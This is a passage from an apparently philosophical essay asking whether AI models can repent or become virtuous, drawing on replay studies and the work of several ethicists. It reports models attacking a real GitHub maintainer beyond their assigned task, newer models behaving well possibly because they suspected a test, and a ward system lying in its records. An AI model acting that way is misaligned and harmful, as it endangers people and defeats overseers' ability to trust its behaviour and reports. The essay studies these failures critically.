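| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
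| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 didn't attack in the replays of the original incident either, but most of the other models frequently did, including Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of Anthropic's own replays, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models.

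Maimonides's test puts the sinner back in the same situation, but in life the situation is never exactly the same. The nurse will never have the same patient, dose and tiredness twice, whereas researchers can replay a model from the same point in its task hundreds of times.

But the newer Anthropic models also suspected much more often that they were being tested for alignment, meaning whether an AI behaves as its developers intend. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2 per cent of its runs in the 100 scenarios. Järviniemi and colleagues say that models that suspected such a test in the replays generally didn't attack. The researchers therefore can't tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from noticing the test. A model that behaves well because it thinks someone is watching may be abstaining out of something like fear, which wouldn't pass Maimonides's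 test.

Suspicion doesn't prove that the newer models behaved well only for show. An honest nurse who notices a camera above the medicine cupboard would have told the truth without it. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would need scenarios that the newer models believe are real, or a way to suppress the suspicion and see whether the attacks return.

The test also excludes those who refrain from wrongdoing because they are unable to do it, and GPT-5.5 may be an example. It never tried to deliver malicious code in the 100 scenarios, a record as good as Opus 5.5's, but the main reason it gave for stopping was an obstacle. Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 mostly stopped for the same reason. Stopping because of an obstacle isn't moral reform, and Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such models might attack more often where attacking is easier.

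In the simulation, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. If it acted on that belief, it may have attacked more often than it would have attacked real people. Its attacks still went beyond its assigned task, and Mythos 5's mistake about the real maintainer shows how risky it is to excuse a model because it believes that nobody is real.

The test also has to be taken by the agent that erred. Mythos 5 attacked the maintainer in July and attacked again in the replays, but there is no evidence that anyone retrained it in between. Opus 5.5, the only model that never attacked in the replays, is a different model that had no part in the original attack. Even if we treat the whole line of models as the sinner, we would need to know whether the incident played any part in training the newer ones. Otherwise their good behaviour may have nothing to do with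 the error.

### Whether a machine could feel remorse

Even if a future model passed a better version of the test, without suspecting that it was being tested and with every opportunity to attack, Sparrow would deny that it had repented. He thinks it makes no sense to attribute remorse to a machine.

Sparrow begins with a man called Adam, whose father is in a coma. The doctors can probably save him, but if they don't, the father's organs could save three other people. Adam asks an app that predicts what a panel of ethicists would advise, follows its advice and sleeps soundly. Sparrow finds this a caricature of moral thought. Nobody would object if Adam used an app to work out a mortgage, because anyone could do that calculation for him. But the decision about his father is Adam's own, and if he comes to think it was wrong, his remorse will be about what he himself decided, whatever the app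 said.

Sparrow's argument against moral machines then goes roughly as follows:

1. A being can make ethical decisions only if it makes sense to suppose that it could feel remorse for them.
2. This makes sense only if guilt could blight its life, forgiveness could transform it, and others could pity it for having become a wrongdoer.
3. It also makes sense only if we could distinguish real remorse from a false appearance of it, which we do by means of people's faces, bodies and voices.
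4. Machines have neither lives nor bodies of the right kind.

One objection is that the third step is about our evidence, not about the machine. If a filing cabinet felt remorse, it would feel it even though we had no way of finding out. Sparrow and Flenady (2025) reply in *The Testimony Gap* that their claim is about concepts, and ask what it would mean to say that something like a filing cabinet felt remorse. We can distinguish a person's remorse from irritation at the consequences because the two look and sound different. They say the words have no content where nobody could draw such distinctions even in principle.

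This argument is stronger than the objection implies, but it relies heavily on the face. A man with complete facial paralysis can feel remorse. Sparrow and Flenady could answer that he belongs to a kind of being whose remorse we generally know how to recognise. Even so, we often judge remorse without seeing anybody. A letter can convince us that its writer is sorry, and thirty years of changed conduct can convince us more. Järviniemi and colleagues could tell, without a face to look at, that Mythos 5's statements about harm didn't guide what it did. They could therefore distinguish an acknowledgement that matters to an agent's conduct from one that doesn't. This is different from distinguishing remorse from the absence of feeling, and someone who thinks remorse must hurt will say that only the second distinction counts.

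The requirement about a life is harder to meet. Guilt can't blight the existence of something that runs for one night and keeps no record. A system that had worked on the ward for years, remembered its lie, lost the nurses' trust because of it and slowly regained that trust would come closer to what Sparrow requires. He says he struggles to imagine a machine with the necessary individuality, and suspects that if one existed, we might no longer be sure it was a machine.

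Gogoshin (2023), in *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, questions the first step, arguing that something that isn't human might notice what matters morally, and be moved by it, without being able to feel or express remorse. Gogoshin agrees that remorse seems especially important to human morality, but treats this as a feature of how humans work. Imagining guilt often keeps people from doing wrong, remorse afterwards reforms them, and we tend to trust only people who are capable of it. Remorse may also be tied to empathy, which may be the root of human moral knowledge and motivation.

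This reply seems right, although it doesn't establish that a machine could be moved in this way. Sparrow still has to show that remorse is essential and not just the human way of being moved. Gogoshin adds that most human wrongs come from practical failings such as selfishness, impulsiveness and weakness of will, not from ignorance, and suggests that machines may be more likely than humans to follow their own ethical advice. The replays make this look too hopeful, because Mythos 5 could give the right answer about the maintainer when asked and still attack him when it had a task to finish.

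### Whether a machine could become virtuous

Virtue ethicists have a different reason for thinking that machines can't improve morally. In a 2022 article, Mihaela Constantinescu and Roger Crisp argue that a virtuous person does the right thing, with the right feelings and in the right way. They say robots can't meet any of these requirements and can only behave as a virtuous person would.

Groff and Symons, in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, are willing to suppose that a machine could acquire reliably good habits. They argue that it would still lack *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, Aristotle's term for the ability to see what to do in a particular situation, including when to break a rule. In their example, someone has promised to water a colleague's geraniums on the same day as a concert by a band they have always wanted to see. Many adults would think it forgivable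 to break the promise, but a well-meaning teenager might insist that it must be kept. Groff and Symons think that machines could at best reach the level of such a teenager, because no rule or set of training examples can specify how to rank honesty, kindness, fairness and other considerations in every case.

Groff and Symons give the example of a DeepMind chatbot that was trained to follow 19 rules but couldn't decide between them when they conflicted. Current models are much better at discussing such conflicts, but Groff and Symons mean their argument to apply however good machine learning becomes. They say that a trained system only extrapolates from its examples, whereas wisdom isn't a regular pattern of any kind. If human brains follow regular patterns, the argument seems to exclude human wisdom as well. Groff and Symons accept that anyone who believes in practical wisdom must reject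 the idea that all causes amount to regular sequences, which is a lot to give up for the conclusion.

Even if they are right, moral agency doesn't require wisdom, since teenagers are moral agents. A boy who lectures his sister about a broken promise, sees that he has hurt her, and is gentler the next time has changed morally, although he isn't yet wise. So a machine that could never become wise might still learn from doing wrong. The claim that machine learning systems can't reflect critically on the principles behind their training is more damaging, because if it is true, their mistakes could never lead them to question those principles.

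### Whether the change is the system's own

Lu (2026) similarly argues in *Meta-ethics and AI* that a military drone isn't reflecting morally if it gets better at sparing medics and reporters because its simulated training rewards it for doing so. In Lu's view, the drone has only learned to earn more points. An AI would reflect morally if it examined its own moral framework and revised it after finding an inconsistency. Lu doesn't think it would necessarily have to be conscious to do this.

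Brophy (2025) deliberately sets a lower standard in *Black Box Deployed*, assuming that language models aren't moral agents and asking only whether they behave reliably enough to use in morally important roles. That may be all a hospital needs to know before using a system on a ward. One of Brophy's ten criteria is corrigibility, or openness to correction. But a pump with a replaceable sensor is also open to correction, so corrigibility in this sense isn't the same as being able to change morally.

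Lu usefully contrasts feedback from outside with reflection from within, but people's moral education usually involves both. Parents reward children for sharing and scold them for biting long before the children can examine a principle. Gogoshin points out that human values also come at least partly from outside, and that on one standard view they become our own when we endorse them on reflection. If so, an artificial system's values aren't necessarily its developers' just because the developers began the process.

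However, a parent has to work through what the child notices, fears and understands, while a developer can adjust a model's weights to fit a score, which is closer to what the surgeon does in altering the nurse's brain. Some training makes more use of the model's own judgement. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises its own answers against written principles and rewrites them, and the developers then train it on the rewritten answers. If the night system identified its own false entry, explained what was wrong with it, and became more honest through training on that explanation, its criticism would have helped to produce the change.

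The system's criticism of its own lie might still have no effect on its later behavior, because training on anyone's truthful records might have produced the same change. Engineers could test this by training one copy on its own explanation of the lie and another only on corrected records, then checking which copy reported a patient's fall. If the first copy did better, that would be some evidence that its understanding of the error mattered. It wouldn't show that the copy cared about the patient, but the same doubt arises about a student nurse who explains her mistake very well.

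Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which describes the character the company hopes to give its models, says that Claude will sometimes make mistakes, including serious ones. It says Claude should care about the consequences, take ownership of its mistakes, and try to learn from them as a mature adult would, but without tormenting itself or demanding perfection.

A follower of Gaita might object that Anthropic wants the benefits of remorse while discouraging the pain. But fear often makes wrongdoers worse. The nurse lied because she was afraid for her job, and the night system gave a similar reason for its lie. An agent that could face its mistakes calmly might admit them more easily, though its ownership of them could become as empty as Copilot's apology for the $130. The passage describes what Anthropic hopes Claude will do, so it isn't evidence that Claude does it.

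In the constitution, Anthropic acknowledges that its understanding of ethics is limited and hopes that where Claude sees further, it will help the company see better. Lawfare notes that Claude may refuse even Anthropic's instructions if it judges them sufficiently unethical. This leaves room for the kind of critical reflection Lu describes. But Anthropic also concedes that training shapes Claude's agreement with the constitution, so that agreement is weak evidence that the document is right or that its values are Claude's own.

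Children raised to accept their parents' values are in a similar position, since their approval of their upbringing is partly a product of it. But many later meet people who live differently, notice where their parents were wrong, and change their minds, sometimes because they are ashamed of something they did. A model can also encounter objections to its values in a conversation and come to agree with them. At present, though, it can't make this change last by itself. Someone has to keep its notes or train it on what it concluded, and a developer who dislikes the conclusion may choose to do neither.
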